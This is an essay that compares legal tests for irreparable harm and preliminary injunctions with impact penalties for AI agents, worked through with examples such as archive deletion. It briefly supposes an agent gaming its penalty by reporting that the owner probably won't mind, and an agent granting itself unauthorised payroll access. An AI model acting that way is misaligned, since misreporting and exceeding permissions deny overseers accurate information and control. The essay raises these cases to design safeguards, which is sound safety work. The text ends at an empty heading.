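Irreparable harm is harm that a court's final judgment could not adequately remedy. It overlaps with irreversible harm, but the two are not the same. Wrecking an ordinary car may be irreversible, but it isn't irreparable in the legal sense, because the owner can buy a similar car with the damages. A city that wrongly bans a march for a month can reverse the ban, but the harm is still irreparable because the marchers can't get that month back and money is a poor substitute for it.

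### Two ideas in one phrase

The phrase "irreparable or irreversible" covers both losing the ability to change course later and losing something that money cannot measure. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, separates the two because "irreversible" is useless if taken literally, since time runs one way and every loss is therefore irreversible. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and if the government delays an oil project by five years, nobody can use that oil in those years. A literal rule against irreversible change would therefore forbid both drilling for the oil and delaying the project.

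Climate change illustrates irreversibility as the loss of future choices. Some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, and nobody knows exactly how much damage they will do, so early cuts leave later generations more choices. Extinction illustrates irreversibility as a loss that money cannot measure. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2017) means that a species is a different kind of good from money, not that it is infinitely valuable, since people do put prices on the risk of losing one. The paper adds two borderline cases: restoration may be possible but insufficient, or outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is sufficient.

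In a 2023 essay in the *Washington University Law Review*, Brooks argues that judges should consider only the loss of the ability to change course. Lawmakers have already decided how bad each kind of loss is, so a judge who weighs it again counts it twice. An early ruling differs from a final one only because the court will get a second chance to decide, so the judge should ask how much will be impossible to reverse by then. On this view, an effect counts as soon as nobody can reverse it, even if people feel it later. A family's grief, for example, becomes irreversible at the moment of death, even though it may last for decades.

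Brooks's argument doesn't carry over well to AI. It depends on a body of law that already reflects how serious each loss is, whereas a reward for delivering a parcel includes no value for a vase along the route. The designer of an impact penalty has to supply that value, and so needs both ideas.

Separating them gives four kinds of harm:

| | Money is an adequate remedy | Money is not an adequate remedy |
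|---|---|---|
| Someone can restore the earlier state | Law: a customer pays a bill a month late. AI: an agent pays the wrong account and the bank returns the money. | Law: a city bans a march for a month, then lifts the ban. AI: an agent locks a patient out of a clinic's booking system for a week. |
| Nobody can restore the earlier state | Law: a driver wrecks an ordinary car. AI: a robot breaks a plain office mug. | Law: a company fells an ancient wood. AI: an agent deletes the only copy of a family's photographs. |

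Courts decide whether harm is irreparable mainly by asking whether money would be an adequate remedy, while reachability measures depend only on whether the agent can get back to the earlier state. The two tests give the same result for the late bill and the photographs, but different results for the march and the mug.

Even adequate compensation doesn't undo a harm. Brooks cites Ofer Grosskopf and Barak Medina, who point out that compensation usually just changes who bears the loss. After a driver pays for a car they wrecked, there is still one car fewer. An impact penalty that ignored every compensable harm would let an agent destroy any amount of replaceable property, as long as someone paid for it.

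### The kind of harm and its size

In *RJR MacDonald Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1994), two tobacco companies asked the Supreme Court of Canada to delay new health-warning rules while it decided whether the underlying law was constitutional. The rules would have forced them to spend large sums on new packaging. The court explained that "irreparable" describes the nature of a harm, not its magnitude. A harm is irreparable if it cannot be measured in money or if it cannot be cured, usually because one side cannot collect damages from the other. The court's examples of harm that cannot be measured in money were a business forced to close, lasting damage to a company's reputation or market, and the permanent loss of natural resources.

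The companies' loss was purely financial, which would not normally have counted as irreparable in a dispute between private parties. But a company that wins a constitutional case has trouble recovering its costs from the government, so the judges accepted that the harm was irreparable. They still refused the delay, because each company earned well over 50 million dollars a year and might pass on some of the cost to smokers, and because the public interest in health was compelling.

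The case treats whether a harm can be repaired separately from how severe it is, while reachability measures combine the two. The cost of the new packaging is irreparable but bearable, whereas even a billion-dollar debt is reparable if a solvent company will pay it. The case also shows that whether a loss is reparable can depend on who caused it. If an agent ruins stock worth 5,000 dollars, the owner's loss is ordinarily reparable when the operator is liable and insured, but it may be irreparable when the contract excludes all liability. A description of the warehouse would be the same either way, and so would a penalty calculated from it.

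### How likely the harm must be

Environmental damage is often permanent and impossible to remedy with money, as Justice White explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amoco Production Co. v. Gambell* (1987). The Secretary of the Interior had leased parts of the Bering Sea to oil companies. Two Alaska Native villages sued, arguing that the Secretary had ignored a law protecting the hunting and fishing they lived on. The Ninth Circuit halted all activity under the leases. It presumed irreparable damage whenever an agency failed to study a project's environmental effects thoroughly.

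The Supreme Court rejected that presumption. White accepted that money can seldom make up for environmental injury, which is "often permanent or at least of long duration". If such injury is likely enough, the balance of harms will usually favour an injunction. But the trial judge had found that exploration would not significantly restrict hunting or fishing. The companies had committed about $70 million to drilling in the summer of 1985 and could not have recovered it. White also concluded that the law the villages relied on did not apply that far from shore.

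The Court took the same approach to whales and dolphins in *Winter*, which concerned 14 naval exercises over two years in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammals. In its own assessment, the Navy predicted physical injuries to eight dolphins a year, which it expected lookouts to prevent, and 274 disturbances of beaked whales a year. It expected no permanent injury from the disturbances but classed them all as physical injuries because beaked whales are so hard to observe. The total was 282 injuries a year, or 564 over two years, the figure the appeals court used as evidence of harm. Almost all of these were therefore disturbances that the Navy had counted as injuries as a precaution. A penalty based on an agent's own forecasts could punish caution in the same way, because an agent that allowed for effects it couldn't see would receive a larger penalty than one that assumed there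 were none.

The trial judge in *Winter* had found irreparable harm to a "near certainty", but the Supreme Court questioned that finding because the Navy was challenging only two of the judge's six restrictions. Nobody had worked out how likely the harm still was with the other four in place, one of which kept sonar at least 12 miles from the coast. The Court also thought it relevant that the training was long established, rather than a new activity with completely unknown effects. That remark may leave room for more caution about new activities, including many uses of AI agents.

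A requirement that harm be likely works badly when many small risks add up. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each with a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss. A rule that stops the agent only when an action is likely to cause harm would allow all 100, yet the chance of at least one loss is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Courts can avoid this problem by judging a whole programme at once, as they did with the 14 exercises. A penalty proportional to expected loss also avoids it, because each action adds 1% of the penalty for a certain loss.

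Irreparable harm is also hard to prove when an agency has skipped the study that would have supplied the evidence. In *Cottonwood Environmental Law Center v. U.S. Forest Service*, the Ninth Circuit required plaintiffs to prove that irreparable harm was likely, even after a substantial procedural violation of the Endangered Species Act. *No Relief* (2020) argues that this requirement defeats the Act's precautionary purpose, because extinction cannot be remedied.

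### One lynx or all of them

A judge deciding whether harm is irreparable must also decide what has been harmed. Maine allows fur trapping, and leghold traps set for other animals sometimes catch Canada lynx, a threatened species. Section 9 of the Endangered Species Act prohibits trapping even one. *Harming the Tinkerer* (Lutz, 2014) describes a lawsuit in which a wildlife group identified 30 such catches between 1999 and 2006, none covered by a permit. The trial judge still refused to stop the trapping, and the First Circuit agreed in 2010 because the effect on the species as a whole was negligible.

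Other courts disagree about whether to measure irreparable harm by the species or by the individual animal. Judges in Oregon and Montana have measured it by the health of the species. A Florida judge held that the threat of a single unlawful taking is enough, and a judge in Washington, D.C. wrote that requiring a threat to the whole species "would stand the ESA on its head". In *Winter*, the Navy argued that the plaintiffs had shown no harm at the species level, but the Supreme Court decided the case without settling the point.

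Lutz, then at the Animal Legal Defense Fund, thinks both sides focus on the wrong harm. The test for an injunction concerns harm to the plaintiff, who is a person or an organisation. A biologist who has followed one family of lynx for years may suffer irreparable harm when one of them dies, even if the species is thriving. This reading fits the wording of the test, but it leaves an animal nobody watches unprotected until its death affects someone who can sue.

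The species-level approach is hardest to defend under section 9, because that section protects individual animals and Congress created permits for accidental catches. A judge who waits for a threat to the whole species leaves most breaches of the section without an injunction.

A designer faces the same choice when describing the world to an agent. If the description lists each lynx separately, one death makes every state containing that animal unreachable. If it records only the number of lynx, the next litter can restore that number, so the change counts as reversible. The reachability formula works equally well with either description and gives no reason to prefer one. The Endangered Species Act uses both levels, since section 9 protects each animal and section 7 forbids federal agencies to jeopardise the species.

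### When a commitment becomes irreversible

The US Forest Service's handbook distinguishes the two adjectives in NEPA's phrase "irreversible and irretrievable commitments". An irreversible commitment uses up something that nature can't replace within a reasonable time, such as a mineral deposit. An irretrievable one gives up production or use for a period. For example, if land is used for a ski run, the timber that would have grown there in that time is lost even if the run is later closed.

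Courts require agencies to prepare an impact statement before they make such a commitment, so someone has to identify when that happens. The Ninth Circuit did this in *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a dispute over oil and gas leases on about 1.3 million acres of national forest in Montana. No one had drilled a well. Some leases barred the buyer from using the surface without further approval, which the government could refuse. Under the others, the government could impose conditions on drilling but could no longer forbid it.

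The court held that the government made an irretrievable commitment when it sold leases that gave up its power to prevent disturbance of the land, so it needed an impact statement before selling them. It could sell the other leases without one because it kept that power. Neither kind of sale physically changed the forest on the day it was made, and the only difference was whether the government could still decide what happened to the land.

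Control over later decisions had also mattered in *Gambell*. Offshore oil projects go through four stages: a five-year plan, the sale of leases, exploration, and production. The Secretary had to approve any production plan separately and could meet the duty to protect hunting and fishing at that stage. The Secretary estimated a 13% chance that the first set of leases would reach production.

However, an agency that keeps the legal power to cancel a project may be very unlikely to use it once it has hired staff and signed contracts. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), the First Circuit held that an agency that approves a project without properly studying its effects puts the environment at risk by making the project harder to stop later. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction should count that risk as potentially irreparable harm.

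Congress addressed project momentum in section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act, added in 1978. Once an agency has begun consulting about a project, neither the agency nor the permit applicant may make an irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources that forecloses any reasonable and prudent alternative. The rule still allows permanent acts that leave those alternatives open. Suppose a road could cross a valley at three places, one of them beside a nesting site. Surveying all three spends money that can't be recovered, but all three crossings remain possible. Building the approach road to the nesting site may breach the rule if it makes the other two crossings impractical.

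*Conner* also shows the limits of section 7(d). The government wanted to study the effects on protected species in stages, relying partly on section 7(d) to prevent harm in the meantime. The Ninth Circuit instead required a biological opinion before the lease sale, covering the whole project from leasing to production.

Software agents make commitments of this kind when they sign a contract, hand over a password or give an outsider permission to publish. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the outcome now depends on someone else. A reachability measure would register the change only if its model treated that person's decision as beyond the agent's control. Inaction rollouts can help, because they penalize an agent for a falling vase as soon as it lets go. With a lease, they would penalize the agent at signing for whatever drilling the model expects to follow. If the model put the chance of drilling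 at only 13%, the penalty would be low, even though the agent would have completely lost the power to refuse.

A designer could adapt section 7(d) by listing the acceptable ways to finish a task. Let $A(s)$ be the set of those that remain available from state $s$. The agent would need permission for any action that leads to a state $s_t$ for which

$$A(s'_t) \setminus A(s_t) \neq \varnothing$$

The expression means that at least one acceptable plan is available from the baseline $s'_t$ but not from the present state. Relative reachability counts every state the agent can no longer reach, including many that nobody wants, whereas this rule would count only the loss of options that somebody has judged worth having. But it would miss damage that leaves all of those options open, so it could supplement a penalty but not replace one.

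### How often the requirement decides a case

Legal scholars disagree about how much the idea of irreparable harm affects court decisions. Douglas Laycock argued in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (1991) that it rarely determines the final remedy. Under the rule, a plaintiff who has won a case can get an injunction only if damages would be inadequate. But damages are adequate only if the plaintiff can use them to replace exactly what was lost, and judges can nearly always find a reason why that is impossible. When they refuse an injunction, they usually do so for another reason, such as undue hardship to the defendant.

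In 2006, the Supreme Court made irreparable injury a separate requirement for permanent injunctions in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent case. Brooks accepts that the decision weakened Laycock's conclusion for federal courts, but thinks it changed few results outside patent law and notes that state courts have mostly ignored it. In *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions*, Boudreaux (2025) finds a greater effect in environmental cases, where some federal courts now refuse to stop proven breaches of the law because they see no irreparable injury, and some read "irreparable" as "significant". The two accounts are compatible if environmental cases are an exception, which is plausible because their plaintiffs seldom want money.

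The Canadian judges distinguished the kind of harm from its size, and reading "irreparable" as "significant" removes that distinction. A small loss that money cannot compensate for would then get no protection, while a large debt might count as irreparable.

Laycock's argument concerned final remedies. Irreparable harm matters more before trial, when nobody has yet been found liable, but Pleters (2026), in *The Courts of Appeals' Unlawful Injunctions*, argues that it is losing force there too. Since 2020, federal appeals courts have begun to issue preliminary injunctions of their own while an appeal is pending. Pleters describes three cases in which they gave little attention to a trial judge's findings about harm:

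- In a dispute over student loans, a trial judge blocked debt forgiveness but left the rest of the programme alone, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the other parts would harm them irreparably. The Eighth Circuit blocked the whole programme.
- Several states objected to a rule on sex discrimination in schools. The trial judge found that they had offered no evidence of what compliance would cost, but the Eleventh Circuit accepted general statements about time and money.
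- Oregon withdrew funding from a Christian organisation. The trial judge saw a past loss of a kind that money can usually repair. The Ninth Circuit relied largely on a ruling that any loss of First Amendment freedom is irreparable.

Pleters calls this an "effective abrogation" of the requirement. The evidence covers only injunctions that appeals courts issue themselves. It consists of three cases chosen to illustrate a criticism, so it can't show how common the practice is, but it fits Bray's finding that courts are moving towards a test based on the merits alone.

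A designer can borrow the legal definition of irreparable harm without assuming that judges apply it consistently. But a poor measure of harm would do more damage in an impact penalty than in court, because courts that skip over irreparable harm can still rely on the merits of the case, and the penalty has no equivalent term.

### Three tests for the AI measures

The booking system shows how reachability measures miss harm that is reversible but uncompensated. The agent can restore the patient's access at any time, so without discounting, the relative reachability penalty is zero. If restoring access takes one step and the reachability discount is 0.99, no state is more than 1% harder to reach than before. The penalty is then at most 0.01 at each step, whether the patient misses a routine check-up or a cancer diagnosis. The measure depends on how quickly the agent could undo the lockout,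 while a court would consider what the patient lost in the meantime. Attainable utility also misses this loss, because the agent itself can still book appointments.

Reachability measures also count trivial permanent changes. Suppose a room has one vase, which can be whole or broken, and a machine that can print one receipt, so there are four possible states. Breaking the vase or printing the receipt leaves the agent able to reach only two of them, since neither can be undone. Undiscounted relative reachability therefore gives each action a penalty of 0.5. An inaction baseline solves part of Sunstein's problem, because time passes in the baseline too and the agent isn't penalized for a lost afternoon. It doesn't help with the receipt, which exists only because the agent acted. A court would quickly reject a claim that printing the receipt was irreparable harm, either because paper is cheap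 or because nobody has lost anything.

The last test concerns scarcity. Relative reachability penalizes each further broken vase less, so the third adds only a quarter as much to the penalty as the first. But courts applying species law are most concerned about the last survivors. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court halted a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because completing it threatened the last known snail darters, a small fish. In the lynx case, the First Circuit compared the trapped animals with the snail darter and found their situation much less dire.

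Section 9 still protects each animal when the species is plentiful, so a penalty modelled on both parts of the Act would combine a fixed charge with one that rises as numbers fall. If $n$ animals remain, the charge for killing one could be

$$a + \frac{b}{n}$$

where $a$ reflects the individual animal and $b$ the survival of the species. With $a = 1$ and $b = 100$, killing one of 1,000 animals costs 1.1, killing one of ten costs 11, and killing the last costs 101. Random auxiliary goals produce a similar rise for the vases, but only as a by-product of the way their average value falls, and they would do the same for the last three receipts in a roll.

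Even this penalty is weaker than the rule in *TVA v. Hill*, since an agent with 102 points to gain would still kill the last animal. The Court refused to weigh the dam against the fish because Congress had already decided that endangered species came first. The dam went ahead only after Congress passed a special Act in 1979.

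## How should irreversible harm be weighed against the cost of holding back?

In *TVA v. Hill*, Congress had already ruled out sacrificing a species to complete a dam. Usually no such rule exists, and someone must compare the harm an action may cause with what is lost by not taking it. In an impact penalty, the weight β sets the balance between the two. If β is too low, the agent breaks the vase, and if it is too high, the agent stops moving, as it did in SafeLife.

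People can lose things for good while an agent waits, so setting β too high is not always the cautious choice. In the Florida lake, trees kept dying while a court order held the water steady. An idle agent incurs no penalty under an inaction baseline, so only the task reward can account for such a loss, and raising β makes that reward count for less.

### The cost of each mistake

A judge can also err in either direction when ruling on a preliminary injunction. In 1978, the legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed that judges choose the course likely to cause less irreparable harm to the parties' legal rights. Judge Richard Posner turned this idea into a formula in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd.* (1986).

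A small maker of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, a far larger company, which sued for breach of contract. The trial judge ordered the maker to respect the contract until trial. Two months later the maker, already in financial trouble, filed for bankruptcy. Posner reasoned that a judge who has to act on incomplete evidence should minimise the cost of being wrong, by granting the injunction only if

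$$p\,H_p > (1-p)\,H_d$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. $H_p$ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and $H_d$ is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting. Harm to outsiders goes on the left if refusing would cause it and on the right if granting would.

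Suppose the distributor has a 60% chance of winning and would irreparably lose $2 million without an injunction, while the maker would lose $4 million with one. The left side of the formula is 0.6 × $2 million, or $1.2 million, and the right side is 0.4 × $4 million, or $1.6 million. The judge therefore refuses the injunction, even though the distributor is more likely to win the case. Posner offered the formula as a summary of the usual four-factor test and did not want it to become a "quantitative straitjacket".

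Brooks's complaint about double counting applies to this formula, which multiplies a legal probability by a social harm even though they are on different scales. Similarly, a doctor can test for obesity with either body mass index or waist size, but multiplying them gives a number with no clear meaning.

Brooks also thinks the formula lets judges replace the law with their own policy views. In one case, the Comanche Nation sued to stop another tribe's casino, and the dispute depended on a treaty and regulations. The judge put off the legal question and blocked the casino after weighing the other tribe's lost income against the risk of crime and the Comanches' loss of authority over the land. Those considerations would not normally have decided, after a full trial, who had the right to control gambling there. Brooks prefers the Supreme Court's approach to a 2021 rule that required many workers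 to be vaccinated or tested. Once it found the rule unlawful, the Court declined to weigh billions of dollars in compliance costs against the government's estimate of 6,500 lives saved.

### How much each choice locks in

Brooks would keep the merits and add one other factor, the share of each choice's effects that becomes permanent before the judge can reconsider. Call the two choices A and B, and let $p$ be the probability that A will prove right after a full hearing. $\Omega_A$ (omega) is the share of A's effects that will be permanent by then, and $\Omega_B$ is the share of B's.

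If the judge picks A and A is right, the judge has avoided the part of B's effects that would have become permanent, which is $\Omega_B$. If A is wrong, the judge is stuck with the permanent part of A's effects, which is $\Omega_A$. Brooks treats a permanent mistake in either direction as equally bad, so the judge should pick A when

$$p\,\Omega_B > (1-p)\,\Omega_A$$

In Brooks's main example, a prisoner about to be executed raises a new argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional. The judge expects to reject the argument after a full hearing in a year, but sees a 40% chance of accepting it. Choice A is to postpone the execution (a stay), and choice B is to let it go ahead.

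The execution makes all of choice B's effects permanent at once, so $\Omega_B$ is 100%. To estimate $\Omega_A$, Brooks compares a year's delay with ten years in prison. The year incurs a tenth of the prison costs ($200,000 out of $2 million) and about a tenth of the risk of escape. But it makes none of the justice or cruelty of the execution permanent, since those would be the same a year later. Brooks puts $\Omega_A$ at 5% overall. The left side is then 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 and the right side 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the judge should grant the stay. With these values of $\Omega$, a stay is right whenever the prisoner's chance of success is above about 5%.

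Brooks admits that the 5% is arbitrary, because combining the effects means deciding how important each one is. The choice hardly matters in this example, because the stay locks in at most a tenth of any effect on the list, so the right side can't exceed 0.06.

When $\Omega_A$ and $\Omega_B$ are equal, they cancel and the judge simply decides who is more likely to be right. This can happen in two ways:

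- The effects of both choices build up steadily. In an Illinois case, a homeowners' association wanted a resident's pet bear removed. If the judge changed course after a tenth of the relevant period, the bear could still spend the other nine tenths at home, or the neighbours could spend them without fear.
- Both choices are permanent at once. If protesters want to march next week, the march will be over before any full hearing, so the judge has only one chance to decide.

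An agent that has to accept or reject an offer by noon is in the second position. If it can't change either answer later, it has no safer option to fall back on, and irreversibility alone gives it no reason to prefer refusing.

### Delete now or ask tomorrow?

Suppose an agent clearing a company's storage finds an old archive with no backup. It can delete the archive now or ask the owner tomorrow. Keeping the archive costs 2 dollars a day for the 100 days left on the storage contract. Based on similar files, the agent estimates a 10% chance that the owner wants it.

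Let A be asking tomorrow and B be deleting now. Deletion locks in all its effects, while a day's wait locks in 1% of the cost of keeping the archive. The first row of the table applies Brooks's rule to this case, and the other rows change one fact each:

| Situation | $p\,\Omega_B$ | $(1-p)\,\Omega_A$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only copy, no hurry | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 | Ask |
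| The system keeps deleted files for 30 days | 0.10 × 0 = 0 | 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 | Delete |
| The disk will fill tonight and customers' orders will be lost | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 | Delete |

In the last row, 90% of the harm from keeping the archive would happen overnight. Holding back would then be expected to cause more irreversible harm than acting, because the owner is so unlikely to want the archive.

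But the rule doesn't account for what the archive is worth. If an archive has only a 0.5% chance of being wanted, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.00995, so under the rule the agent should delete it, whether it holds an old software installer or the only copy of a family's photographs.

Brooks leaves the size of each loss to the law, but an agent's designer has to supply it. Let $V_B$ be the loss if the agent wrongly deletes the archive for good, and $V_A$ the loss if it wrongly keeps the archive for good. The agent should ask when

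$$p\,\Omega_B V_B > (1-p)\,\Omega_A V_A$$

Keeping a useless file for the whole contract wastes 200 dollars, so waiting a day wastes 2 dollars. If the photographs are worth 10,000 dollars to the family, the left side is 50 dollars and the right side is 1.99 dollars, so the agent asks. For an installer worth 10 dollars, the left side is only 5 cents, so the agent deletes it.

This is the Leubsdorf-Posner rule with each irreparable harm split into the size of the loss and the share of it that becomes permanent. Brooks's rule is the special case in which $V_A$ and $V_B$ are equal, so the two rules conflict less for an AI designer than they do in legal theory. Splitting the harm is useful because an agent may be able to detect that a file has no backup without being able to tell what the file is worth.

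### Waiting in order to learn

When the aim is to keep a court's options open, Bray would have the judge consider the downsides of inaction, the downsides of action and the prospect of learning more about both.

To estimate the costs of inaction, the judge asks which remedy might be lost, how much it is worth and how likely the court is to need it. That likelihood depends on both who wins and which remedy the court then chooses. If a buyer has a 60% chance of winning a dispute over a house, and a 50% chance after winning that the court orders the sale instead of awarding damages, there is a 30% chance that the court will need the house to remain unsold. The costs of action are the losses from the injunction that nobody could make good if the defendant won.

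Bray treats learning as a separate variable that the judge can't convert into the same units as the two costs. A judge learns from the evidence the parties uncover and from events outside the court. When a plaintiff challenges a new regulation, for example, an order that protects only that plaintiff lets the court see how the regulation affects everyone else. The court has much less to learn about a rule that has been in force for decades. An agent could similarly try a new heating schedule in one building before using it in a hundred.

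US courts already have a short-term injunction called a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, but it expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. Bray sees nothing special about 14 days. Very weak evidence might justify a one-day order, and better evidence a hundred-day one. Judges could also delay the start of an injunction, set a date for it to end, or turn it on and off at intervals and watch the results.

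For an agent, a time-limited order would be a hold with an expiry date. The agent might postpone the deletion for a day because a folder's name looks important, then check who last opened the files and ask that person. When the hold expires, the agent should decide again using what it has learned. If it deleted the archive whenever nobody replied, an owner on holiday would lose the files. An on-and-off order would resemble blocking access to the archive one day a week to see whether anyone complains. That test is reversible, but it would miss someone who needs the files only once a year.

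Holds also have downsides. Bray advises judges to stop when they find an option that is good enough rather than try to prevent every possible harm. Even the simpler of Waghmare and Sufi's two rules needed more than one approval per ordinary run on average, and people who receive that many requests may stop reading them. $H_d$ should include both the time it takes someone to answer and the harm from the delay.

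An early decision can also affect later ones. Bray worries that judges who have publicly predicted the outcome will find it hard to change their minds. The evidence for this is weak, since Brooks found no study that directly tested judges, and the main experiment involved undergraduates pretending to make investments. Brooks suggests assigning a new judge to the next stage if the effect proves large. A company could similarly have a different person or system review the agent's hold.

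### Bonds from either side

A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction in US federal court must post a bond, a promise of money to cover the losses of anyone the court wrongly restrains. Rule 65(c), reproduced in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, sets this requirement and exempts the federal government. Bray notes that courts often ignore the requirement.

An injunction bond reduces $H_d$ because losses the bond covers are no longer irreparable. In the stapler example, a bond of 3 million dollars would cut the maker's uncovered loss from 4 million to 1 million. The right side of the formula would fall from 1.6 million to 0.4 million, and the judge would grant the injunction.

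Some scholars would grant an injunction to every plaintiff who posts a sufficient bond and has some claim on the merits. Leubsdorf (2007), in *Preliminary Injunctions*, argues that courts should still consider the strength of the claim and the irreparable harm each side could suffer.

A defendant can also offer a "no-injunction bond". If it would cover all the plaintiff's losses, $H_p$ falls to zero and the plaintiff no longer needs an injunction.

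Both kinds have equivalents for an agent. Whoever asks the agent to stop would post the equivalent of an injunction bond. A colleague who wants the archive kept until Friday could promise to pay the $2 a day if the files turn out to be useless. This would discourage careless objections but also silence people who can't afford to pay, so a company might charge the colleague's department instead.

The agent's operator would post a no-injunction bond. If the archive contains market data that the company could buy again for 5,000 dollars, the operator could set aside that sum and let the agent delete the files immediately. No deposit would make it acceptable to delete the photographs. An impact penalty can't replace a bond in either case, because subtracting points from an agent's reward doesn't compensate anybody.

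### Gains that nobody can take back

The Leubsdorf-Posner rule counts only losses. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, argues that courts should also count undeserved gains that nobody can reverse. In Lichtman's example, a company with a patent on a chemical process that reduces mutations in animal cells sues a rival researching a similar process. If the judge wrongly lets the research continue, the patent holder suffers, but the rival also makes progress it had no right to make, and other companies have less reason to look for a lawful alternative. If the judge wrongly stops the research, the patent holder gains protection it doesn't deserve.

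Let $B_p$ be the plaintiff's irreparable benefit from an injunction, and $B_d$ the defendant's irreparable benefit if the judge refuses one. Under Lichtman's extended rule, the judge grants the injunction when

$$p\,(H_p + B_d) > (1-p)\,(H_d + B_p)$$

Ben-Shahar (2007), in *Against Irreparable Benefits*, replies that gains are usually easier to measure than losses. A court can count an infringer's sales and take away the profit, but it has to guess how many sales the patent holder would otherwise have made. Ben-Shahar also thinks Lichtman counts the same thing twice, because a party's harm is the benefit it misses. In Ben-Shahar's example, a patent holder earns $100 with an injunction and $40 without one, while the rival earns nothing with an injunction and $25 without one. The injunction is therefore worth $60 to the patent holder and costs the rival $25.

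The charge of double counting doesn't fit Lichtman's formula, which puts a party's loss and the same party's gain on opposite sides. Suppose, using Ben-Shahar's figures, that every gain and loss is irreparable and the patent holder has a 35% chance of winning. Under the Leubsdorf-Posner rule, the judge grants the injunction because 0.35 × 60 = 21 exceeds 0.65 × 25 = 16.25. When benefits count too, the judge refuses it because 0.35 × 85 = 29.75 is less than 0.65 × 85 = 55.25. The harms and benefits now total 85 on both sides, so they cancel, as the Ω terms can in Brooks's rule, and the decision depends only on the merits.

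Petty (2007), in *The Relative Weight of Irreparable Benefits*, accepts that gains matter but would give them less weight than losses, because most people, like the duck hunters, mind losses more. In one experiment, people given a coffee mug typically wanted $5.25 for it, while buyers would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75. If gains count at half weight, the comparison above becomes 25.4 against 35.75, and the judge still refuses.

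Lichtman's formula could be used to refine Turner and colleagues' penalty for AI agents, which counts every gain in what an agent can do. Under the formula, a gain counts against a decision only to the extent that the decision is likely to be wrong. Rescuing a vase would add almost nothing to the penalty, because the owner is very unlikely to object, while an agent giving itself unauthorised access to the payroll system would add a great deal.

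If the agent earned its reward by deleting files the owner wanted, the reward is an undeserved gain. A designer could withhold it until the owner has had time to object, which is equivalent to taking away an infringer's profits.

Lichtman would still give the merits the most weight, because courts are good at judging legal arguments and bad at valuing harm. Bray takes the opposite view and quotes a judge in a logging case. The legal question in that case needed much more work, but both sides agreed that more than 1,600 acres would be logged without an injunction. They disagreed about how much damage the logging would do.

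An agent is often in the logging judge's position. It knows that deletion will remove every file, but it doesn't know whether the owner would approve or what the files are worth. Asking the owner can settle both.

### Single numbers and ranges

Laycock saw some value in the Leubsdorf-Posner formula because it shows how the factors relate. But he objected, in a passage from the 1991 book that Bray quotes, that the symbols can't stand for single numbers even in theory, because each covers a range of possible developments with a different probability at every point. Judges can instead compare rough categories, such as a strong or weak case and harm that can or can't be fixed after judgment.

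An agent can make a serious mistake by relying on a single typical value. Suppose that out of 100 archives like the one it has found, 90 are unwanted, nine are worth 100 dollars each and one is worth 50,000. Asking costs 20 dollars of somebody's time. If the agent uses the typical value of a wanted archive, it compares 0.10 × 100 = 10 with 0.90 × 20 = 18 and deletes the files. But the ten wanted archives are worth 5,090 dollars on average, which raises the first figure to 509, so the agent should ask.

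The formula can therefore handle a range if the agent averages over all of it. But the agent may not know that rare, valuable archives exist, since it could delete dozens of others without finding one.

Many decisions don't need an exact figure. In the earlier example, the archive costs only 2 dollars to keep for another day. Suppose the chance that the owner wants it is between 2% and 20%, and its value is between 500 and 50,000 dollars. The left side is then between 10 and 10,000 dollars, and the right side is always below 2. Whichever values are correct, the agent should ask. If the answer changed within the range, the agent could refer the decision to a person, much as Laycock leaves close cases to a judge's overall judgment.

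### What is left of a fixed weight

The Leubsdorf-Posner rule can be rearranged to show what β would have to be. An agent should act without waiting when the cost of holding back, $H_d$, is at least

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,H_p$$

An agent with an impact penalty acts when its gain from acting is at least $\beta d$, where $d$ is the deviation. The two rules agree only if $\beta d$ equals the expression above. If the archive is worth 5,000 dollars to an owner who wants it, and deleting it counts as one unit of deviation, the right weight depends heavily on $p$:

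| Chance that the owner wants the archive | Weight β needed, in dollars |
|---|---|
| 0%, because the owner has approved the deletion | 0 |
| 1% | 51 |
| 10% | 556 |
| 50% | 5,000 |
| 90% | 45,000 |

No fixed weight can fit every row, although the deletion has the same physical effect in all of them. A fixed weight also gives the agent no reason to ask first. If the owner approves the deletion tomorrow, the agent receives the same penalty as if it had deleted the archive today without permission, and it has lost a day. If the weight depends on $p$, approval removes the penalty and refusal makes it prohibitive, so the agent can gain by asking.

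A fixed β can still work where the odds and the stakes hardly vary, as in a warehouse where almost every breakage is unwanted and costs about the same. Elsewhere, β can set how many points of reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of harm. The designer has to make that value judgment, and it needn't change from one action to the next. But the chance that the action is unwanted, the share of its effects that will become permanent and what is lost by waiting all have to be estimated case by case.

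An agent that supplies these estimates can lower its own penalty by reporting that the owner probably won't mind. Sellers of carbon credits similarly gained from pessimistic forecasts of deforestation. The estimate of $p$ should therefore come from the owner, or from a system that gets no reward when the agent finishes its task.

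## What is a lost option worth?

An agent that keeps an old archive for one more day to ask the owner about it gives up 2 dollars for a better-informed decision. Economists worked out how to value that kind of trade in the 1970s, while studying wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, studied irreversible choices about which people will learn more later. In such cases, an ordinary comparison of expected values makes the irreversible choice look better than it is.

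### A valley with two possible futures

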